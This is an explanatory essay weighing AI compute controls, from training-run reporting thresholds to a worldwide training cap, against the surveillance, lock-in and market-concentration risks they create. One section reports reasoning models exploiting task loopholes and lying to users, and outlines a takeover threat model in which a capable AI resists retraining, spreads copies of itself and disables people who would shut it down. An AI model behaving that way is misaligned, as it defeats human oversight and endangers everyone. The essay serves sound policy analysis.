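# Compute controls against catastrophic AI: weighing the risks they reduce against the risks they create

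## Compute controls and the dangers on both sides

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A compute control is a rule or device that a government uses to monitor, ration or limit the use of those chips. Some controls are modest, such as a requirement to report very large projects. Others would let officials switch off chips remotely or forbid large-scale AI training worldwide. Advocates of compute controls hope to prevent a catastrophe, above all the creation of an AI system that humans can no longer correct.

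An authority strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project would also control computing power, which economies and governments increasingly need. Whoever holds that authority could use it for other purposes, which might cause a different kind of catastrophe.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt, led by the United States and China, to all AI training above a fixed size. The four researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admit that their agreement opens "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course carries more of that risk. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj weighs the same kind of proposal and reaches the opposite conclusion. The essayist, who had a leading role in advising the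 US government on chip export controls, fears that a regime with that much control over the world's chips could produce a permanent authoritarian society, and thinks this danger is probably the greater one. Such a future might be worse than extinction, because it could contain vast suffering.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. thedavidsj accepts some export controls and some identity checks on customers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty has drawbacks. They still disagree about how severe a control can become before it creates more danger than it removes, and the answer depends a good deal on the particular control.

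### Training, running and counting

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces from a given input. During training, the developer feeds in enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve at some task, such as predicting the next word. Engineers call each use of the model after training, such as answering a question or writing code, an inference.

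A training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inferences together account for most AI compute. So a rule about large training runs affects a few very big projects, while a rule about running models could affect nearly everyone who uses one.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform 990 trillion operations a second, and that a real training run gets about 30% of that. At this rate, one chip would need more than 10,000 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred thousand chips would need about 39 days.

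Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. The largest it had observed by late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000. At the same efficiency, the whole site working on one job would take about five days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI projected that three sites would reach a million or more H100-equivalents by November 2026. The compute used to train leading language models has also grown, by roughly five times a year since 2020. The largest training run with a figure in Epoch AI's summary of key findings was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

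### Why governments can control compute

Besides compute, AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and they give four reasons. (Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the nineteen, call readers' suspicion on that score healthy.)

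Large concentrations of compute are easy to detect. A big AI data centre covers the area of several football fields and needs a great deal of power and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an open database, tracks such sites from satellite images and building permits, so a private group with no inspectors can already do much of the detection. But a photograph of a building does not show what is running inside it, and a determined state might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

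The owner of a chip can also withhold it. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, can cut off a customer, and two customers cannot use the same processing power at once. Algorithms are different because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also easier to measure than the talent of a research team, for which nobody has a good unit. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Governments could make more use of this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the approaches of the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures reported by the developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

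The last reason is that the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A handful of governments can therefore decide who gets chips. Chip design is less concentrated than it was when Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a rival type of chip, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Ansari warns that time is running out to introduce controls in hardware while manufacturing is still concentrated enough for them, and that the most important mechanisms still need years of development.

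Better algorithms also weaken the case. Every year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold lets increasingly capable models through. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any given time will still need the most compute, as long as extra scale keeps improving performance, and that few developers will be able to afford them. This reply does not apply to narrow models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch a lot of harmless research.

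Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute policy under three headings.

- Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A duty on developers to notify the government of their largest training runs is an example.
- Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, cite the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US pilot programme that gives researchers access to publicly owned machines.
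- Enforcement means preventing or answering breaches of the rules. A manufacturer could, for instance, build chips that make fast connections with only a small number of others, so that a buyer could not assemble thousands of them into one machine for training. Nobody had yet made such chips when Heim and colleagues described them.

Compute controls work regardless of the intentions of the people using them. A register of chips, for example, is as useful to an official looking for political opponents as to one looking for a reckless laboratory.

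### The risk that controls are supposed to reduce

The target risk of a measure is the risk its advocates want it to reduce. Compute controls have several target risks, including the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but the strictest proposals mainly address misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

Training adjusts a model's weights, which number in the hundreds of billions or sometimes trillions, until its outputs score well. Developers don't write the model's goals directly, so it acquires whatever tendencies produce those outputs. Scher and colleagues point out that developers can neither read a model's goals from its weights nor edit the weights by hand to install a goal they choose. If a weak model behaves badly, the developer can notice and retrain it. A much more capable system might be able to prevent that. It could break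 into other computers and spread copies of itself, or disable the people who would shut it down or build a competitor. It might also do enormous damage merely as a side effect of pursuing a goal that gives no weight to human survival.

Current models provide some evidence for the early part of this story. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, tend to exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, and Scher and colleagues note that this happens despite developers' best efforts to stop it. This is good evidence that today's training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. It is weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would go from cheating on tasks to seizing control, because nobody has built such a system. People disagree widely about how likely that outcome is, as a later section discusses.

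Researchers have found that a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute increases, so a ceiling on the size of training runs blocks the most direct route to more capable systems. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow that work too. The resulting delay prevents a catastrophe only if the ceiling lasts until people have learned how to make such systems safe. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until then, possibly for decades. They would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would meanwhile let permitted training runs produce more capable systems.

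There is also reason to act before training rather than after it, because anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can run copies on relatively few chips. Even if the developer never releases the weights, a thief may obtain them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how models are used cannot contain the worst risks on their own.

### How a control could do harm

A countervailing risk is one that the measure itself creates or increases. Five of them come up again and again in arguments about compute.

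*Surveillance.* A regulator needs records of customers, chips and computing jobs to learn who is training what, and those records can reveal what companies, researchers and sometimes private individuals do with their computers. Officials can later use the records for purposes the original law did not cover, which is known as function creep.

A government that decides who may use large amounts of compute can entrench itself by favouring its allies, denying compute to its opponents and keeping the most powerful AI for its own police and army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how this entrenchment could become permanent, or "locked in": AI surveillance could identify dissenters, and a world government with no rival states could last for an extremely long time.

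Compute controls can entrench the few firms that already own much of the industry's computing capacity. Audits and licences burden newcomers more than companies with large legal departments, and the biggest companies are also best placed to lobby for rules that suit them. As a result, competitors drop out or never start.

Compute controls could create new security holes. If an official can disable a chip remotely, a hacker, a hostile state or a misaligned AI system may find a way to do it too. Central records of who owns which chips and what they are used to train would also attract spies.

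*Evasion and a separate chip supply.* Buyers who cannot get the best chips legally may smuggle them, rent them abroad or link larger numbers of weaker ones, and a large country has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain. Compute then moves beyond what the regulator can see or stop, and the most dangerous projects may end up with less oversight than before.

Evasion and security holes can worsen the risk that a compute control is meant to reduce, even if no government ever abuses the control. Surveillance has dangers, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that it could also help catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup.

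The risks that compute controls create depend heavily on how closely a regulator has to look. Sastry and colleagues would leave consumer hardware alone, and they estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022. They also hope for technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation had complied with the rules, perhaps in a single bit of information. But thedavidsj spent many months searching for a mechanism that could identify excessively risky computations while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

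The essayist also rejects a popular comparison between AI chips and uranium. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can guard them without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose tools, so controlling them strictly means intruding on the people who use them. This objection is weak against a rule based on how many hours a customer rents chips, since cloud companies already record that for billing. It is much stronger against a rule based on what the chips are computing, and the technology that might answer it is not ready. In Ansari's survey, the mechanisms that a treaty would most need, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained, were also the least mature.

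### From reporting duties to a worldwide cap

After a section on how to compare one risk with another, the cases run roughly from mild to severe:

1. Reporting and licensing of large training runs. Developers tell a government about runs above a compute threshold and, in stricter versions, need its permission.
2. Identity checks on cloud customers. Providers establish who is renting large amounts of compute, and keep or report that information.
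3. Location tracking for exported chips. A technical or physical check confirms that a chip is where its owner says it is.
4. Off-switches and licences built into chips. A chip stops or slows down unless an authorised party permits it to run.
5. A worldwide cap on AI training. Nobody, in any country, may train a model above a fixed size.

The order is approximate, since a licence that officials can refuse may be more restrictive than a location check. In the remaining case, there is no new compute law, but governments can still watch people using their existing powers, and a few companies can still accumulate control over AI.

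## How to compare one risk with another

A measure against one danger often produces another, and regulators of medicines, cars and drinking water faced this problem long before anyone proposed to ration AI chips. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), by the policy analyst John D. Graham and the law professor Jonathan Baert Wiener, sets out a general method for dealing with it. The regulator looks at every important risk that a measure would change and tries to reduce the total. Graham and Wiener coined the terms target risk and countervailing risk.

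### Sorting the risks

Graham and Wiener classify risk tradeoffs by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. This gives four kinds of tradeoff, which Rascoff and Revesz reproduce as a two-by-two grid in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*. The compute examples below are hypothetical.

| Kind | Type of harm | People harmed | Example from health and safety | Possible effect of a compute control |
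|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | A ban on cyclamates, sweeteners linked to cancer, led consumers to saccharin, which scientists then linked to cancer too | Developers evade a ban by moving to a hidden data centre, where nobody notices a misaligned system in time |
| Substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in tap water may mean fewer cancers but more infections among the people who drink it | A worldwide cap on training lowers humanity's risk from misaligned AI and raises its risk of permanent dictatorship |
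| Transfer | Same | Different | Recycling lead batteries exposes workers and neighbours of the smelter to lead | An off-switch meant to prevent AI attacks on hospitals in the exporting country lets hackers disable hospital computers in the importing one |
| Transformation | Different | Different | Fuel-economy rules reduce toxic exhaust but put drivers in smaller, less safe cars | Identity records collected to stop a dangerous AI project help a government find dissidents |

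The boundaries between these categories are loose. Rascoff and Revesz point out that the people who drive small cars are largely the same people who breathe exhaust fumes. With AI the overlap is complete, since a takeover by a misaligned system would threaten everyone, including dissidents. The categories are still useful because they show how hard each comparison will be. An offset is the easiest to assess because both sides involve the same harm to the same people, and a large enough offset means the measure fails to reduce the harm it targets. With a transformation, somebody has to weigh one group's liberty against another group's safety.

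### Weighing them

Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, lists the type of harm and six other attributes on which he and Graham would compare risks once an analyst has identified them.

- Probability: how likely is the harm, with the measure and without it?
- Severity: a leaked customer record and a prison sentence are both harms from surveillance, but of very different size.
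- Number exposed: how many people could suffer the harm?
- Certainty. Two analysts may both put a risk at 1%, one from thousands of recorded accidents and the other from a guess.
- Distribution, meaning who bears the harm and whether they also get any of the protection.
- Timing: a chip register creates a privacy risk as soon as it opens, whereas the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may be years away.

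A countervailing risk can be real and still too small to matter. In the 1990s industry groups challenged new American limits on ground-level ozone. Ozone damages the lungs, but it also blocks some ultraviolet light, so the groups argued that the limits would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. A federal appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider the point. The agency did so and in 2001 concluded that the extra harm was negligible compared with the benefits of the limits, although two economists complained, as Rascoff and Revesz report, that the agency had given the science too little weight. So an opponent of compute controls needs to show not only that officials could misuse a record but also how large that danger is.

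The ozone case also shows that losing a benefit can count as a harm. If a cap on AI training delayed a medical treatment, the patients who died in the meantime would belong in the comparison. Graham and Wiener count such losses, but not the general loss of income that a costly rule causes. Poverty is bad for health, but they exclude this effect because any government spending has it. Rascoff and Revesz see no principled difference between the two kinds of loss, but they also give an example of such reasoning going badly wrong. In 1992 the White House budget office held up workplace limits on more than six hundred air contaminants, arguing that the expense would make workers poorer and therefore sicker. Congressional auditors found that the office had used this argument to avoid a legal ban on weighing costs against benefits.

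Nobody can trace every consequence of a rule, and trying to would delay useful rules for ever. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) proposes minimising the combined burden of analysing side effects and of the mistakes that come from ignoring them. Further study is worthwhile only while it has a decent chance of changing the decision.

### The general formula, and what it did with airbags

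An analyst who has estimates for each risk can add them up:

**Net change in expected harm = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) × hᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the probability of harm *i* without the measure, pᵢ′ is its probability with the measure, and hᵢ is the size of the harm if it happens. Σ means adding the results for all the risks that the measure changes. A negative total means the measure reduces expected harm.

Suppose a rule lowers the chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 for each of a million drivers and raises it by 1 in 5,000 for each of 100,000 children. The rule would prevent 100 expected deaths among the drivers and cause 20 among the children, so expected deaths would fall by 80 overall.

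The baseline, pᵢ, is easy to get wrong. Wiener gives the example of workers who remove asbestos or clean up toxic waste. Some will have accidents, but some would also have had accidents in other jobs, so only the difference is due to the clean-up. Similarly, an analyst of identity checks on cloud customers should count only the surveillance that the checks would add to what a government already does.

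Wiener cites real numbers for early American airbags. They are totals that the federal road safety regulator published in 1997, covering the years since carmakers introduced airbags in the 1980s.

| Airbag | Lives saved | People killed | Net change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver side | 1,500 | 19 drivers | −1,481 |
| Passenger side | 164 | 32 children | −132 |
| Both | 1,664 | 51 | −1,613 |

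Every harm here is one death, so hᵢ is always 1, and the counts replace probabilities summed over everyone in the cars. Airbags saved about 33 people for each one they killed, which looks like an overwhelming case for them.

Passenger airbags look much worse on their own. They saved about five people for each one they killed, and all 32 people they killed were children, who make up 63% of all the airbag deaths. Regulators had required airbags mainly to protect adults, so most of the 164 people saved were presumably adults, and children as a group were probably worse off with a passenger airbag than without one. Graham and Wiener would call this a transfer, because the harm is still death on the road but it moves from adults to children. Passenger airbags would still show a net benefit unless an analyst counted each child's death as more than five other deaths. Someone could accept that calculation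 and still think it wrong to protect adults at the expense of children who had no say.

The two figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. Investigators can identify the 51 people killed but not the 1,664 saved, because the second figure depends on an estimate of how many people would have died in the same crashes without an airbag. This problem is extreme for compute controls. A control that prevents a catastrophe may leave no sign that it did, while the companies it ruins and the people it exposes will be easy to find.

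### Reducing both risks at once

Engineers could have weakened the airbags, which would have saved some children but led to the deaths of some adults. Wiener plots such choices along a curve, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. As long as the technology stays the same, more protection against one risk means less against the other. A risk-superior move shifts the whole curve outwards, so that both kinds of protection can improve.

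In this case there were two such moves. Parents put children in the back seat, and manufacturers developed airbags that adjust to the person in front of them. The first needed no new technology, which is a good reason to look for a change of procedure before funding an invention.

Risk-superior moves are so attractive that people may assume one exists. For compute, the obvious candidate is the privacy-preserving check that thedavidsj looked for but did not find. Until somebody builds it, an analyst has to compare the controls that are available.

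### Does the method favour doing nothing?

Rascoff and Revesz argue that Graham, Wiener and other advocates of the method look for unintended harms but ignore unintended benefits. For example, tighter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Almost any regulation will look worse than it is if an analysis leaves out such benefits. Rascoff and Revesz think the omission has political roots, since the method developed alongside campaigns to cut regulation under President Reagan in the 1980s and a Republican Congress in the 1990s. Graham later ran the White House office that reviews federal rules.

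Graham and Wiener did mention unintended benefits in their book, but argued that they would be rarer than unintended harms. In their account, organised groups lobby to be rid of a risk and the regulator moves it onto people who aren't taking part in the discussion, while no comparable pressure produces unintended benefits for outsiders. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this explains, at most, the cases in which risk moves to different people. Those are only two of the four kinds of tradeoff, and lobbying doesn't cause all of them.

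The evidence supports the critics' view that such benefits are common. *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020) found that side benefits made up a significant share of the measured benefits of major American air-quality rules from 1997 to 2019, and determined whether the net result was positive in nearly half of cases. Wiener replied in 2020 that the book had called for analysts to count both side harms and side benefits. Proper use of the method therefore includes side benefits, even if its early users left them out. For instance, identity checks aimed at reckless AI developers might also help the police catch fraudsters who rent servers, and the formula can include that benefit as another negative term.

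Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* instead criticizes Graham and Wiener's main advice, to "treat the whole patient", as too abstract to be of much use. Esty would hand the comparison to a small group of experts with authority over many agencies, as the judge Stephen Breyer had proposed. A former official of the Environmental Protection Agency, he defends risk analysis against environmentalists who see it as a way to block regulation. He is also convinced by Graham and Wiener's explanation of why regulators neglect side effects. The people harmed often have no voice in the decision, dramatic accidents such as oil spills attract more attention than slow damage from burning coal, and the law gives each agency a narrow job.

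Graham and Wiener endorsed a modest version of this, along with several changes to Congress and the courts, but they were wary of giving a "physician king" the power to settle every tradeoff. Their caution makes more sense for compute than it did for drinking water, because an authority with too much power is one of the main risks that Esty's experts would have to weigh, and they might work for that authority.

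### The closest precedent

Solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space. Like a strict compute regime, it would be a worldwide intervention against a worldwide danger, and it could go wrong for political as well as technical reasons. *Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022) assessed it with Graham and Wiener's method. Wiener was one of the paper's seven authors.

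The most researched technique is to release reflective particles, or gases that turn into them, high in the atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did much the same and cooled the world by about 0.3 to 0.5°C over the following two years. Once the equipment existed, a programme might cost a few billion dollars a year.

Felgenhauer and colleagues compare a world that uses geoengineering with one that doesn't, under three scenarios that combine it with different amounts of other climate action. For the target risk, climate change, they expect large benefits, including fewer heat extremes and slower ice melt, along with some new problems such as shifts in regional rainfall. The countervailing risks include changes to the ozone layer, acid rain in clean regions and war between countries that disagree about the programme. Another is "termination shock", in which the warming that the programme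 had masked would arrive very fast if it suddenly stopped, because the particles last only a year or two and need constant replacement. The unintended benefits seem to be small.

Their point about quantity matters most for compute. More geoengineering would lower the climate risk further, but it would also raise the countervailing risks. They suggest, without calculating it, that total risk might be lowest at a low or intermediate level, just enough to reduce peak warming while countries cut their emissions. Compute controls might have a similar best level somewhere between a reporting requirement and a worldwide ban. They might not if only a complete halt can prevent a catastrophe, because every milder control would then carry some danger of abuse and add little safety.

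A worldwide cap on training could also have a termination shock. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, developers might have ten years of unused improvements in chips and algorithms to apply all at once.

Felgenhauer and colleagues think governing geoengineering may have more in common with arms control than with environmental treaties. In the later *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, Wiener et al. (2025) propose starting with regular international assessments and an open monitoring system, which they think supporters and opponents could both accept.

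Duncan McLaren has repeatedly criticised the comparison. *Comparing the risks of climate change and geoengineering* (2023), his post on Legal Planet, raises the possibility that an attempt at geoengineering could itself set off a nuclear conflict. The threat of a climate catastrophe would then not be enough to settle the comparison, since geoengineering might cause a catastrophe too. McLaren has since called the 2022 analysis lopsided because it covers the physical effects at length, drawing on many modelling studies, but the political effects only briefly. He also objects that it relies on good governance to contain the dangers of geoengineering, although governments have so far failed to govern emissions well. He adds that methods built for everyday problems like road safety are poorly suited to threats to civilisation.

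Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener reply in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* that such critics have misunderstood the method. They argue that a proper analysis compares many policies, includes political dangers nobody can quantify, and leaves room for different ethical views about the result. They add that studying geoengineering doesn't mean endorsing it, and that refusing to study it wouldn't stop a country from trying it.

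This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't fully answer McLaren's point about governance. An analyst can follow every step and still assume competent, honest officials on only one side of the comparison. Supporters of compute controls may compare a well-run treaty with a reckless race between companies, while opponents may compare a tyrannical treaty with a careful industry. Such assumptions largely decide the result before anyone has estimated a probability.

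### Harms that cannot be undone

Regulators were able to fix the airbag because it failed repeatedly, in crashes that investigators could study. Wiener recommends designing regulation around this kind of learning, with continuous monitoring and regular reviews in which officials can change rules that work badly. He makes an exception for risks that could end civilisation or all life, because they are too rare to learn about from experience and too destructive for regulators to wait and see what happens. He thinks these risks are the strongest case for precautions, although the precautions may themselves create what he calls "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs".

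Strict compute controls involve this sort of tradeoff. Human extinction would be permanent, and a locked-in world government might be nearly permanent. There are no accident statistics for either, so the probabilities in the formula must come from arguments and expert judgement. The harms are so large that a tiny change in probability can outweigh everything else in the sum. The total therefore depends mostly on the numbers people know least about, as the later comparison of sizes shows.

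One cautious rule is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But if the worst outcome is extinction without controls and permanent tyranny with them, the rule doesn't settle whether to adopt controls until people agree on which of those is worse. Someone who shares thedavidsj's fear of vast and endless suffering could use the rule to reject strict controls, while someone who thinks nothing is worse than extinction could use it to demand them.

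Giving extra weight to reversibility is easier to justify. If two measures have about the same expected harm, but a later government could easily repeal only one of them, that one leaves more room to correct a mistake. This tends to favour mild controls, but it doesn't always favour delay, because a government that waits for better evidence about misaligned AI may get it too late to act on. Repeal also sometimes fails to undo the harm a measure has caused. If spies have copied a register of chip owners, a legislature can abolish the register but can't recover the copies.

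Some of the smaller harms do repeat, so a regulator can count leaked records, smuggled chips and customers whom a provider wrongly turned away, and adjust the rules as cases build up. This is worth doing, but the counts are only indirect evidence about the chance that an AI system or a government will take permanent control.

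## Reporting and licensing of large training runs

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on how the state should regulate AI, describes a threshold as a simple rule under which a regulator compares some quantity, such as the FLOP of a training run, with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. In practice, the developer estimates the size of the run and checks whether it exceeds the legal threshold. If it does, the developer may have to file a report, test the model or wait for permission, and the dangers of requiring reports are very different from those of requiring permission.

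### Estimating the size of a run

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

**Training FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip actually achieves. With the chip speed and the 30% utilisation used earlier, a run on 20,000 H100s for 60 days comes to:

20,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that California and New York use. The run would pass the EU threshold on its twentieth day but need 195 days to reach the states' threshold.

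The developer can make a similar estimate before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies already do this because a large run costs millions of dollars. A law can therefore require notice in advance.

Small errors rarely matter. At 40% utilisation, the example comes to 4.1 × 10²⁵, which is still on the same side of both thresholds. The definition of training matters more. Heim and Koessler would count the main run but not later fine-tuning, which usually added about 1% to the total. New York counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

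### The rules in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model |
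| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a registration statement |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The Commission can change the threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so.

The law New York first passed differed somewhat from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties without being specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments bringing it closer to California's, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recounts in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, traces the safety plan requirements, including the definition of catastrophic risk, directly to the Californian law.

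The amended text, which the New York State Senate printed in January 2026, puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. All developers above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

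This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The reports may therefore help officials notice a dangerous model, but the public will learn little from them about what the government does with one.

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report their largest training runs and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

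### Reports and licences

None of the three current laws requires a licence, which would bar a developer from proceeding until an official approved. New York's law comes closest in form, because a large developer may not build or operate a frontier model there without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the regulator cannot refuse the statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

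So far, licences exist only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight schemes for international agreements on AI. Two of them, by Miotti and by Aguirre, would require licensing or monitoring of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁷. Grok 4's training run used about half the compute of that upper limit, so the ban would soon block leading developers' largest runs, if it wouldn't already.

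Some proposals fall between reporting and licensing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield suggests that passing a threshold could trigger an audit before training starts, and that access to the newest chips could depend on joining the scheme. A reporting duty with that condition would have much of the force of a licence, since a developer without chips can't train a large model.

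### How rules could protect the biggest firms

The main risk these rules create is that they could entrench the companies already in the lead. The most familiar cause is the fixed cost of compliance. If lawyers, tests and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a company with $500 million would spend 1%.

The burden could be severe for a small developer near the European threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions. At their rental price of $1.80 per chip per hour, the same run would cost about $17 million if utilisation were 30%. An extra $5 million would therefore raise the cost of the run by 30% to 70%. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it would add only 3% to 7%.

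More developers will cross a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A rule written for a few very large companies could then apply to many smaller ones, unless legislators raise the threshold or add a second test such as New York's revenue limit.

Large companies can also shape the rules. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for oversight of the most powerful AI systems, and Microsoft published a blueprint for regulation. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites both in describing the industry's role in the push for regulation, and criticises that year's licensing proposals as vague and short of evidence. But a request for regulation is poor evidence that a company wants to hold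 back competitors, because a company worried about the risks would make the same request.

Companies have also lobbied against regulation, including an earlier AI safety bill in California. Such lobbying is more likely to produce a weak rule than one that shuts out newcomers. In New York, it could continue after the law takes effect, because the regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation and the companies it supervises fund the regulator.

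Under a licensing system, officials could favour an incumbent by refusing, or perhaps just delaying, its rivals' licences. A developer that has rented 20,000 H100s at $1.80 an hour each pays about $860,000 a day whether or not it may use them, so a two-month delay costs it about $52 million. A company with many other uses for its chips could absorb that more easily than one with a single product.

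### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best-measured comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertisements, host videos or count visitors. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied whether the law changed which vendors websites chose.

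The researchers studied more than 27,000 websites popular in the EU, the United States, Canada or worldwide. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited each site through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded every vendor the site contacted. Before the deadline, they found over 375,000 links between sites and vendors.

| Measure | One week after the deadline | End of 2018 |
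|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to its earlier level |
| Market concentration, all vendors | +17% | Back to its earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Market concentration, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative share. Three-quarters of the fall in vendor use came within two days of the deadline, so it is hard to attribute to anything else. A separate study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained market share while most other vendors lost it.

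The later figures are harder to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison, so the recovery may be partly ordinary growth. Regulators also imposed no fines on this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have resumed their old habits once they saw that nobody was being punished, in which case a strictly enforced law could have a more lasting effect. The data contain no prices, so they don't show whether anyone paid more as a result.

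The comparison applies only partly to AI. The GDPR covered small vendors as well as large ones, and a website could face a fine of up to 4% of its owner's global revenue. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept the large vendors because those vendors offered a better product or a lower legal risk. A compute threshold exempts most developers, and a hospital or bank that buys AI from a small developer breaks no rule by doing so. Customers therefore have much less reason to drop small developers.

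The study is good evidence that a well-meant rule can help dominant firms within days, through choices its drafters may not have expected. Earlier researchers similarly found that limits on advertising made the cigarette and alcohol markets more concentrated. A reporting duty on a few very rich companies would not necessarily do the same. A licence is more of a concern, because customers may well avoid a supplier whose next product might never get approval.

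### Restricting who may build AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) criticise licences more generally, grouping them with export controls and bans on releasing model weights as "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people can have powerful AI. They argue that such policies concentrate the market, and that this is itself a security problem. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Fewer researchers would also have the close access to leading models that safety work needs.

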